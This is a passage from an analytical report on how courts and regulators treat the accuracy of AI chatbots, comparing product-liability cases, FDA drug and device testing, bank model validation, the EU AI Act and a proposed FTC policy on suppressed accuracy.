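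Florida's legal claims also separate unreliability from other harms. The state treats unreliability mainly as deception. OpenAI advertised a product that could help run a farm or manage someone's health, and the state says the advertisements didn't mention that the product can be wrong. The claims under strict liability, which makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless, are based on suggestions of self-harm and violence, along with cognitive decline and addiction in teenagers. Those claims incorporate the facts alleged elsewhere in the complaint, including medical advice, but Florida doesn't argue in them that a false answer is itself a defect.

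The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies partly on the Oxford trial for its claims about medical advice, but misdescribes it. According to the complaint, the AI misdiagnoses people as often as they would misdiagnose themselves. In the trial, however, people made the final judgement, and the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. A parallel charge is that it falsely called them "trustworthy and reliable". The examples include dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice, suicide, violence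 and paranoia. The states also object to how OpenAI collects children's data. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas followed on 23 October.

OpenAI's reply to the eight states was mostly about teenagers. The company said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that under-18s need a parent's permission, and that the version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm, violence and eating disorders (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". Its closest response to the charge of unreliability was that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). No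 product is perfect, and the legal question is how imperfect one may be before its maker has to warn people or pay for the damage.

The remedies Florida wants have little to do with accuracy. It has asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order might not stop ChatGPT from giving a parent the wrong dose for a child.

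### Mushrooms, flight charts and horseradish

Courts ruled on who was liable for false information long before chatbots existed. In 1988 two people in the United States picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G. P. Putnam's Sons, which had imported the book from Britain, and in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*.

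The judges reasoned that strict liability is meant for physical things, such as a tyre that bursts, and doesn't extend to the ideas and expression in a book. They feared that people would hesitate to share ideas and theories if they might have to pay for every injury that followed. The plaintiffs' negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no general duty to check the facts in its books.

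The same court had taken a different view of flight charts. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings that seemed to have the same scale, though one covered five times the distance of the other. The written figures were correct, but in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) the court upheld a finding that the chart was defective, because pilots use such charts to take in the figures at a glance. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) the court held the same chart-maker liable for reproducing a faulty landing procedure that the government had designed.

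The *Winter* judges had to explain why a mushroom guide was different from a chart. They wrote that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the guide was like a book about how to use a compass. They also remarked that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might count as a product. The remark isn't binding because the case didn't involve such software, but lawyers suing AI companies could cite it to argue that AI software is a product.

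In *KRONE* (2021), the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product under the EU's 1985 directive on product liability. The Austrian newspaper had printed a tip about treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish, and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court reasoned that the advice was a service and had nothing to do with the qualities of the printed paper. It left open whether the reader could sue on some other ground, such as negligence.

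The horseradish tip is a smaller version of the painkiller problem. It gave a precise instruction about health, and one wrong unit caused the injury. All three links were present, but the strict rule still didn't apply.

### How newer law treats software and its output

In 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace the 1985 one. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted personal data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a family could claim for a child's liver damage but not for money lost by missing a tax deadline.

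The directive also helps people who can't inspect how a system works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, provided the victim shows that whichever it presumes is likely.

But under the preamble, information is not a product, and the rules don't cover the content of digital files such as e-books. A chatbot's developer can argue that a wrong dose is information, like the horseradish tip. The victim can answer that the software produced the dose by malfunctioning. The text is unclear on this point, so national courts will probably have to send the question back to the EU's Court of Justice.

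A federal court in Florida faced the same difficulty in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, when it let a mother continue her suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expression in its replies. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the distinction.

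The distinction between design defects and expression works well for claims about age checks or addictive design, but poorly for wrong answers. If the painkiller chatbot gives a wrong dose because its designers never made it ask about the bottle, the parent can point to a design defect. But if the chatbot learned a wrong dosing table, the defect and the expression are nearly the same thing.

In another ruling of May 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court dismissed a defamation claim over a false answer that nobody had acted on. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement, which it had made up. The journalist soon worked out that the story was false and never published it. The court dismissed the claim partly because OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the story.

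### Whether a chatbot is more like the book or the chart

The *Winter* judges protected books so that people would not be afraid to share ideas. Some of a general chatbot's output deserves the same protection. For example, whether a tenant should be patient with her landlord has no established correct answer, and a developer facing liability for every unwelcome outcome would make the chatbot refuse to discuss it. Readers would lose that discussion, even though the chatbot has no ideas of its own to suppress.

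A dose is different because the parent wants a number rather than a discussion of paracetamol, and she will act on it within the minute, much as a pilot acts on a height read from a chart. The chatbot also takes the child's age and the product and returns an instruction for that child, whereas readers of the mushroom book had to compare what they had picked with a description themselves.

The publisher's best defence in *Winter* is also weaker for an AI developer. Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide, and checking every fact in every imported book would have been a heavy burden. An AI developer trains the system that writes the answer and can test it on thousands of dosage questions before release.

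The comparison with a chart fails because a chatbot's scope is much wider. A chart-maker and a pilot both know that a chart is for landing at a particular airport, whereas a general chatbot takes questions on any subject, and its developer never promised a dose table. The Oxford trial shows another difficulty for courts applying the chart cases, because every pilot reads the same chart, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the user typed. If the parent doesn't mention the bottle, the developer will blame her, and she will reply that the chatbot should have asked.

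A children's dosing assistant is close to the chart in *Brocklesby*, while a chatbot talking about landlords is close to the book in *Winter*. A general chatbot can be close to both within one conversation, which suggests that courts should classify the answer and its use instead of the whole system. If a pharmacy chain's assistant copied a misprinted dose from an official leaflet, the chain might have to pay under the reasoning in *Brocklesby*, even though the mistake wasn't its own, but it would not under *Winter*.

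People can also seek compensation in ways other than those used in these two cases. When the Air Canada chatbot misled a passenger about discounts, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for negligent misrepresentation, without deciding whether a chatbot is a product. But a negligence claim requires proof that the company was careless. A company that never tested the doses its chatbot gives may find it easier to deny knowing about an error than one that tested them and released the chatbot anyway. Courts can correct for this by treating the failure to test as careless in itself, as Florida asks its court to do for safety testing in general.

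## Regulators that test performance as well as safety

Courts usually ask whether a company was careless only after someone has been harmed, but regulators in some industries want evidence that a product is safe and effective before it goes on sale. American medicines are the clearest example. Congress first made companies prove that new drugs were safe and then, 24 years later, that they worked.

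### How effectiveness joined safety in drug law

In 1937 an American company sold a drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by passing a law in 1938 that required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe for the uses on its label. A company could start selling the drug unless the FDA objected, normally within 60 days. But the FDA couldn't require evidence that the drug worked, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article on the dispute over drug regulation.

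Officials found it hard to judge a drug's safety without considering whether it worked. Too much insulin can kill, but many people with diabetes would die without it. The FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have forced the agency to take insulin off the market. The agency had therefore considered whether lifesaving drugs worked, even though companies didn't have to prove it. A chatbot that explains overdoses raises a similar problem, because whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on how much good the answers do.

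In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry, where witnesses complained that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. His proposals might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used the existing safety law to keep it off the American market. But the law hardly regulated experiments, and doctors had given the drug to about 20,000 Americans, 624 of whom were reportedly pregnant. The case supported controls on drug trials more than it supported tests of effectiveness, but Congress required both in October 1962.

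The US Congress's *Public Law 87-781* (1962) required companies to have "substantial evidence" that a drug had the effect they claimed. It defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including studies in patients. Much of the earlier evidence was little better than testimonials from doctors. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, later called the change "a revolutionary requirement", according to the FDA. The law also ended a rule that let companies sell a drug if the FDA had not objected by a deadline.

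Congress also applied the standard to older drugs, after a two-year grace period. *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (Neal Museum, 2024) describes how reviewers re-examined drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962. The FDA says that "literally thousands" of prescription products have been withdrawn or relabeled since 1962 because evidence was missing or new medical facts emerged. That total includes label changes and safety problems, so it doesn't show what share of the older drugs were ineffective. It does suggest that checking only safety had let companies make many claims they couldn't support.

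### Peltzman's count of missing drugs

The extra evidence added a lot of paperwork. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about one drug in 1938 and 430 pages about another in 1958. For an anaesthetic in 1968, it sent about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients had gained from this. He found that the average number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) reaching the American market fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

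To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescription sales and spending on doctors. Projected forward, this relationship predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. Fifteen years of data are not much to base an eight-year forecast on, but a comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

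Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs because of exaggerated claims, demand for those drugs would have fallen as doctors learned from experience, but he found little decline. Hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose their drugs, were slow to buy the new drugs of 1960–62 but had largely caught up with other buyers after four years. Peltzman concluded that the market already penalized sellers of ineffective drugs, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results as the law.

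By his estimate, patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

One of Peltzman's own checks supports the law more than his conclusion does. He counted the new drugs that experts in an American Medical Association guide doubted or thought no better than a cheaper alternative. These made up 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%), but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (10%). He didn't accept this as proof of an improvement because a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. But a sample this small could easily miss a real improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the law did what Congress wanted.

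### What the FDA and its critics said next

The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973. It pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, though Peltzman's model already allowed for that. Its better argument was that he should have counted only truly important new drugs. By the FDA's count, their number had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that "important" was a subjective label, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change.

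The FDA also objected to putting a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. This was a fair objection to his separate work on safety, but his estimate of wasted spending didn't depend on such a value.

Senators pressed Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans couldn't get. He declined to argue about particular drugs, because he was an economist and his case depended partly on drugs that nobody had developed. He did mention practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs on sale in Britain. Practolol's maker later withdrew the tablets, in the mid-1970s, after they had seriously damaged some patients' eyes.

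William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had more success with a drug-by-drug comparison of the two countries. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting drugs early than it had lost through side effects. The FDA took this seriously and found that some of the delay came from its own procedures. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff attributed this to one official who distrusted drug companies and could block approvals. Wardell testified in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly.

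The dispute shows that a performance test can keep good products from people. This loss is hard to see because nobody can identify the patients a missing drug would have saved, and its size depends on how officials run the test. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic paper, found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

Testing a chatbot's performance should usually be cheaper than testing a drug's, judging by the low cost of the Oxford trial. But developers replace their models every few months, so a test that takes a year could finish after the model has left the market. Peltzman's argument about learning from experience is also weaker for a chatbot that gives dosing advice. A doctor sees many patients and may eventually notice that a drug doesn't work, whereas a parent may never find out that a dose was wrong.

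### What made effectiveness testable

A drug company names a use on the drug's label, and the FDA checks whether the drug does what the company claims. For example, a company that wants to sell a pill for high blood pressure doesn't need evidence that the pill treats headaches. A general chatbot has no such label, so a tester would first have to choose a use to test.

The company also has to define an outcome that investigators can measure, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks. For the painkiller chatbot, a suitable outcome would be whether the parent measures out the right dose. This test is more demanding than checking the chatbot's answer, because the chatbot can answer correctly and still fail if the parent misunderstands.

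Finally, investigators need a comparison group. Suppose 100 people with colds take a new pill and 90 are well within ten days. If 90 out of 100 similar people recover just as fast on a sugar pill, the comparison shows no benefit from the new pill. Similarly, suppose 30 out of 1,000 parents who use the chatbot measure out a wrong dose. The chatbot is preventing errors if 80 out of 1,000 similar parents make a mistake with only the leaflet, and causing them if only 10 do.

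Chatbot testers, unlike carmakers, have no baseline unless they use a comparison group, which shows what people would have done without the product.

The drug model fits chatbots badly in one respect, because a pill keeps the same formula after approval while a developer can change a chatbot overnight. The FDA has had to deal with this problem in medical devices.

### When medical software counts as a device

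In 1976 Congress extended the idea to medical devices, and the higher-risk ones now need a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Software counts as a device if a company intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, is an example of an AI system tested for effectiveness. It examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and decides, without a specialist, whether to refer the patient. The FDA considered a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, which compared the system's results with those of expert readers. The system correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it. Separate figures are more useful than an average because a missed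 case can lead to loss of sight, whereas a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary appointment.

Many AI devices face a weaker test. A company can often avoid a new clinical trial by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The company then compares its product with an older device instead of comparing patients who use the product with patients who don't.

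The FDA has also adapted its rules to software that changes. Since 2022, a company has been able to get advance approval for a plan that describes future updates and how it will test them. It can then make those updates without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers of AI devices to test them on data separate from the training data, report results for different groups of patients, and plan to monitor performance after release.

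A general chatbot usually avoids all this because its developer doesn't sell it as a medical product. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited users to connect their medical records but said it did not intend the service for diagnosis or treatment. Regulators can look beyond a company's disclaimers to its advertising and product design. But under a 2021 rule, the FDA won't normally infer a medical purpose just because a company knows customers use its product medically.

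Some software for doctors is exempt for a different reason. In 2016 Congress excluded certain programs that support a health professional's decisions, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA said it would also generally not enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, who are less able to check the reasoning.

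If the pharmacy chain sold its dosing assistant in America as a tool for treating feverish children, the assistant could well count as a medical device. A general chatbot might give a parent the same wrong dose, but no regulator would have tested it for that use. The two products are regulated differently because the companies promised different things, even though the danger to the child is the same.

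### How banks validate their models

Bank regulators care about performance even though nobody's health is at risk. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on this risk.

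The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) describes three parts of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Reviewers check whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, watch whether it keeps working as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened.

Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers (2%) will default, and 350 do. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so the bank would have to find out what had gone wrong. There might have been a recession, in which defaults aren't independent, or the model might have been trained on borrowers unlike the bank's current customers.

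A bank can eventually check its lending model's predictions against whether each borrower repays. The bank also needs reviewers who can challenge the model's developers and have enough standing to get changes made.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the same three parts of validation, but the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The guidance isn't binding, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

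A footnote excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still applies to other kinds of AI. A bank may therefore use it to validate a simple credit-scoring model but not the chatbot that summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer, even though a false summary could lead to the same wrong decision as a faulty score.

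### The dispute over generative AI in banks

The exclusion is explicit, so the argument is about what banks should do without the guidance. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, most banks avoided validating Microsoft's Copilot assistant under the old guidance by classifying it as a productivity tool. The head of AI at one large bank told the site, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Bank of America and Goldman Sachs disagreed, and validated generative models by default before the rules changed.

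Some of the objections to validation are practical. A model can give different answers to the same question, the bank can't inspect a supplier's model in detail, and a slow review might leave the bank behind its competitors.

In a March 2026 paper, Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, recommended that banks formally validate both the generative system and each application built on it before deploying them, although he accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional way. He argues that validation reveals risks such as hallucination so that other controls can deal with them. He bases the recommendation on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well his approach worked.

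A system can be tested even if its answers vary. A bank could take 500 old loan files whose contents its staff have checked, have the chatbot summarise each one five times, and count the summaries that leave out a debt or invent an income. The bank could then estimate how often the application fails at this task, though the test would not explain how the model works.

Sharma considers human review the most important control against hallucination. But the British officials who cancelled visas based on a faulty cheating detector were also reviewing a machine's output. A bank that relies on loan officers to catch errors should also test whether they do, for example by planting false summaries and counting how many they notice.

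Commentators in the trade press have mostly warned banks not to treat the exclusion as permission to do nothing. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to the speed of change, which would soon make any fixed framework obsolete. The footnote supports the warning, since it tells banks to use their existing risk management to guide the controls on tools outside the scope.

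The agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still a plan in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Other officials have moved faster. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite course from the federal agencies.

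On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework treats model validation principles as potentially useful if adapted to varying answers and frequent updates. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare failures that could do serious damage. But it creates no new requirements for banks, so although an examiner can now ask how a bank tests its chatbot, the bank still decides how much testing is enough.

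### Accuracy under the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to make AI accurate. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The same article thus covers both accuracy and security, which a narrow security tester would treat separately.

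The duty covers only high-risk uses. Some are listed in the act, including selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Others involve AI in products such as medical devices, if other EU laws already require an outside body to check them. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about a drug dose. The separate code for general-purpose models treats false answers mainly as a possible cause of much larger harm.

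The act sets no pass mark. The developer has to judge what level is appropriate for the system's purpose and the current state of the technology, then declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. A regulator can challenge that judgement.

The choice of metric can change which system looks better. Suppose a system checks 10,000 benefit claims, 100 of which are fraudulent. A system that flags nothing is 99% accurate but useless. Another that catches 90 of the frauds but also flags 500 honest claims is about 95% accurate, and only about 15% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. A developer who declares only overall accuracy would make the useless system look better and hide the other system's false flags.

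Technical standards are supposed to make the duty more precise. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and told them to treat accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task its developer designed it for. Statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of that ability. This definition is closer to correctness, or to effectiveness in drug law, than to a score on a list of questions. The Commission also wanted the standards to help developers choose and declare suitable metrics and, where justified, to specify how to measure them for particular kinds of system. Developers who follow a standard that the EU has formally adopted can presume that they comply with the matching part of the act.

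The act adopted in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were behind schedule. Under the proposal, the duties would start no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

In *Accuracy paradox*, Li, Yi and Chen (2026) apply their criticism of accuracy to European law. They observe that data protection authorities also treat accuracy as a main remedy for hallucination, and argue that the AI Act and other EU laws deal poorly with subtler distortions such as false consensus. This criticism applies more strongly to the rules for chatbots than to Article 15, because a system that scores credit or sorts benefit claims has a definite task at which it can fail.

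A more practical weakness is that the instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system. A council that buys a fraud detector can read the declared error rates and choose another product, but a person who loses benefits because of the detector may never see those rates.

### The four regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers the test | Property tested | Reference standard | Who tests |
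|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | A company wants to sell a new drug for a stated use | Safety, and effectiveness for that use | Outcomes in a comparison group | The company runs trials and the FDA reviews them |
| US medical devices | A company intends a product for a medical purpose | Safety and effectiveness, to a degree that depends on risk | Expert diagnoses, patients' outcomes or an equivalent older device | The company tests and the FDA reviews the riskier products |
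| US bank models | A bank relies on a quantitative model, other than generative or agentic AI | Soundness, reliability and fitness for the bank's purpose | What happened afterwards, such as actual defaults | The bank or an outside reviewer, with examiners looking on |
| EU high-risk AI | A developer supplies a system for a high-risk use | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Metrics and levels that the developer declares, with standards as a guide | Usually the developer, with an outside body for medical devices and some biometric systems |

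In every case, whether the test is required depends on what the product is for. A specific purpose makes performance testable, but a company can avoid the test by selling a product without one. Drug law has a milder version of this problem, because doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that aren't on its label. But the drug has already passed a test for one use, and a doctor decides whether each patient should take it.

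A regulator could close part of the gap by also requiring tests for widespread uses. If millions of people ask a general chatbot about children's medicines, its developer would have to test those answers whether or not it advertises the chatbot for that purpose. The developer can count the questions, but it would have to analyse private conversations to do so, and the regulator would have to decide how many questions are enough to require testing.

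## Who decides what is true when a government requires accurate output

When a government demands accurate answers from a general chatbot, somebody has to decide which answers count as accurate, because there is often no outcome to check them against. By contrast, the FDA can compare a new drug with a placebo, and a bank can see who repays a loan. The United States, China and the European Union have all made such demands of chatbots, mostly outside safety testing. Depending on the rule, the decision may fall to a purchasing officer, a consumer protection agency, a censor, or the person the answer describes.

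### Truth as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It restricts federal agencies to language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, explained to agencies how to apply the order in memo M-26-04.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the order's definition of truth-seeking. Under this definition, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A chatbot that gave a parent a single daily limit for paracetamol, without mentioning that sources differ, would arguably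 break the rule.

Neutrality means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must request four things from anyone who sells them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
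- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency may ask the vendor for more information if it thinks the planned use requires it. It can request scores on tests of bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, including how the model handles ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one.

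Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The memo prescribes no test questions, answer key or pass mark. If a federal health agency bought the chatbot with the wrong dose table, the vendor could supply all four items without anyone having tested the chatbot on doses. If the agency also requested accuracy scores, the vendor would take them from its own evaluations, and a good score on general knowledge would not reveal the error. The agency would then depend on reports from users, who often can't recognise a wrong dose.

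Vendors thus largely assess themselves. Under the memo, an agency with its own pharmacists could still run a proper test before it buys. Because there is no official test, the government hasn't had to publish an official list of true answers. But an official who receives a complaint about a "biased" answer still has to decide whether the answer was truthful, with little guidance except the order itself.

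That guidance is not neutral. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint submission from those two American digital rights groups and EFF, points out that the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A vendor can guess from the list which errors the government will mind most. The groups accept that this may be lawful when the government is choosing products for itself. They wrote because another agency proposed applying a similar approach to everyone else's chatbots.

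### The theory of suppressed accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it released as a proposal on 1 July, would treat some ways of shaping a model's answers as deception. The law firm commentary in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) lays out the reasoning, which has five steps:

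1. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.
2. AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose, within the limits of the technology.
3. Consumers therefore reasonably expect this.
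4. A company secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim, for example to change its answers about history to correct what the developer sees as past injustices.
5. The company has then misled its customers about what they are getting.

As evidence for the second step, the FTC cites advertisements, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC also cites a figure from a Forbes column that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers. The figure suggests that users would usually miss hidden steering, but it suggests the same about honest mistakes.

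A company can avoid liability by telling users about its other aims. The notice must be prominent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service is insufficient. A larger departure from those expectations requires a more prominent and persistent notice.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC does not consider hallucinations "in and of themselves" a problem under Section 5 of the FTC Act, although a company that misstates how often they happen may be deceiving people. The FTC's position is more lenient than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's earlier guidance on chatbots.

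Oddly, the exclusion means the proposal protects a parent who uses the painkiller chatbot from overspending better than it protects the child from a wrong dose. If the pharmacy chain secretly trains the chatbot to favour the expensive brand while advertising impartial advice, the chain may break the law. If the chatbot gives a two-year-old the dose for an eight-year-old because it learned an incorrect dosage table, the chain probably doesn't break the law, unless it made false claims about the chatbot's accuracy.

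### The claim about state laws

The FTC wrote the proposal because Trump's December 2025 executive order required it to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".

The main example is Colorado, whose original AI act required companies to guard against results that put protected groups at a disadvantage, even unintentionally, such as a hiring tool rejecting more women than men. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC believes the new version could still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

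The FTC argues that a developer worried about this liability might quietly change its model's answers and continue to advertise them as accurate. That would be deception, and obeying Colorado law would be no defence. The FTC (2026) adds in its announcement that such a state law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules, so federal law would override it even though Congress never said so.

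No court has ruled on this. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July. At the end of August 2026, the official record still listed the policy statement as a proposal. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that even a final version would create no new legal duties by itself, because it would only announce how the FTC intends to apply existing law. There is also little past practice to draw on. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) reports that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the exception is a conventional case about misleading advertising.

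### Objections from both sides

Groups that rarely agree have criticized the proposal. The three digital rights groups object that it would make the FTC "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". They ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would regard that as consumer protection. The groups also warn that a later administration could use the same power against model outputs about climate science or vaccine safety.

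Their technical objection is that no unaltered model exists for the FTC to defend. After its initial training, a model only continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers have to choose which answers to reward, and those choices reflect human judgements. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm commentary, likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) share the FTC's concern about accuracy but call the idea that a model's outputs are inherently neutral and reliable a "flawed premise".

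The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, supports the FTC's wish for a single national policy on AI but wants the proposal rewritten. It argues that deception requires a specific false claim, and that no major developer promises perfect accuracy. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek give similar warnings. ICLE thinks a phrase like "truth-seeking" is probably just advertising talk that no court would treat as a promise. It also thinks competition punishes bad chatbots, as when Google quickly revised its chatbot after a public outcry over ideologically slanted output.

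ICLE's point about warnings is weaker than it looks. A notice that a chatbot may make mistakes warns users about accidental errors, but it doesn't tell them that the company is deliberately slanting the answers, which is what the FTC complains about. Competition can't correct the slant either if users don't notice it.

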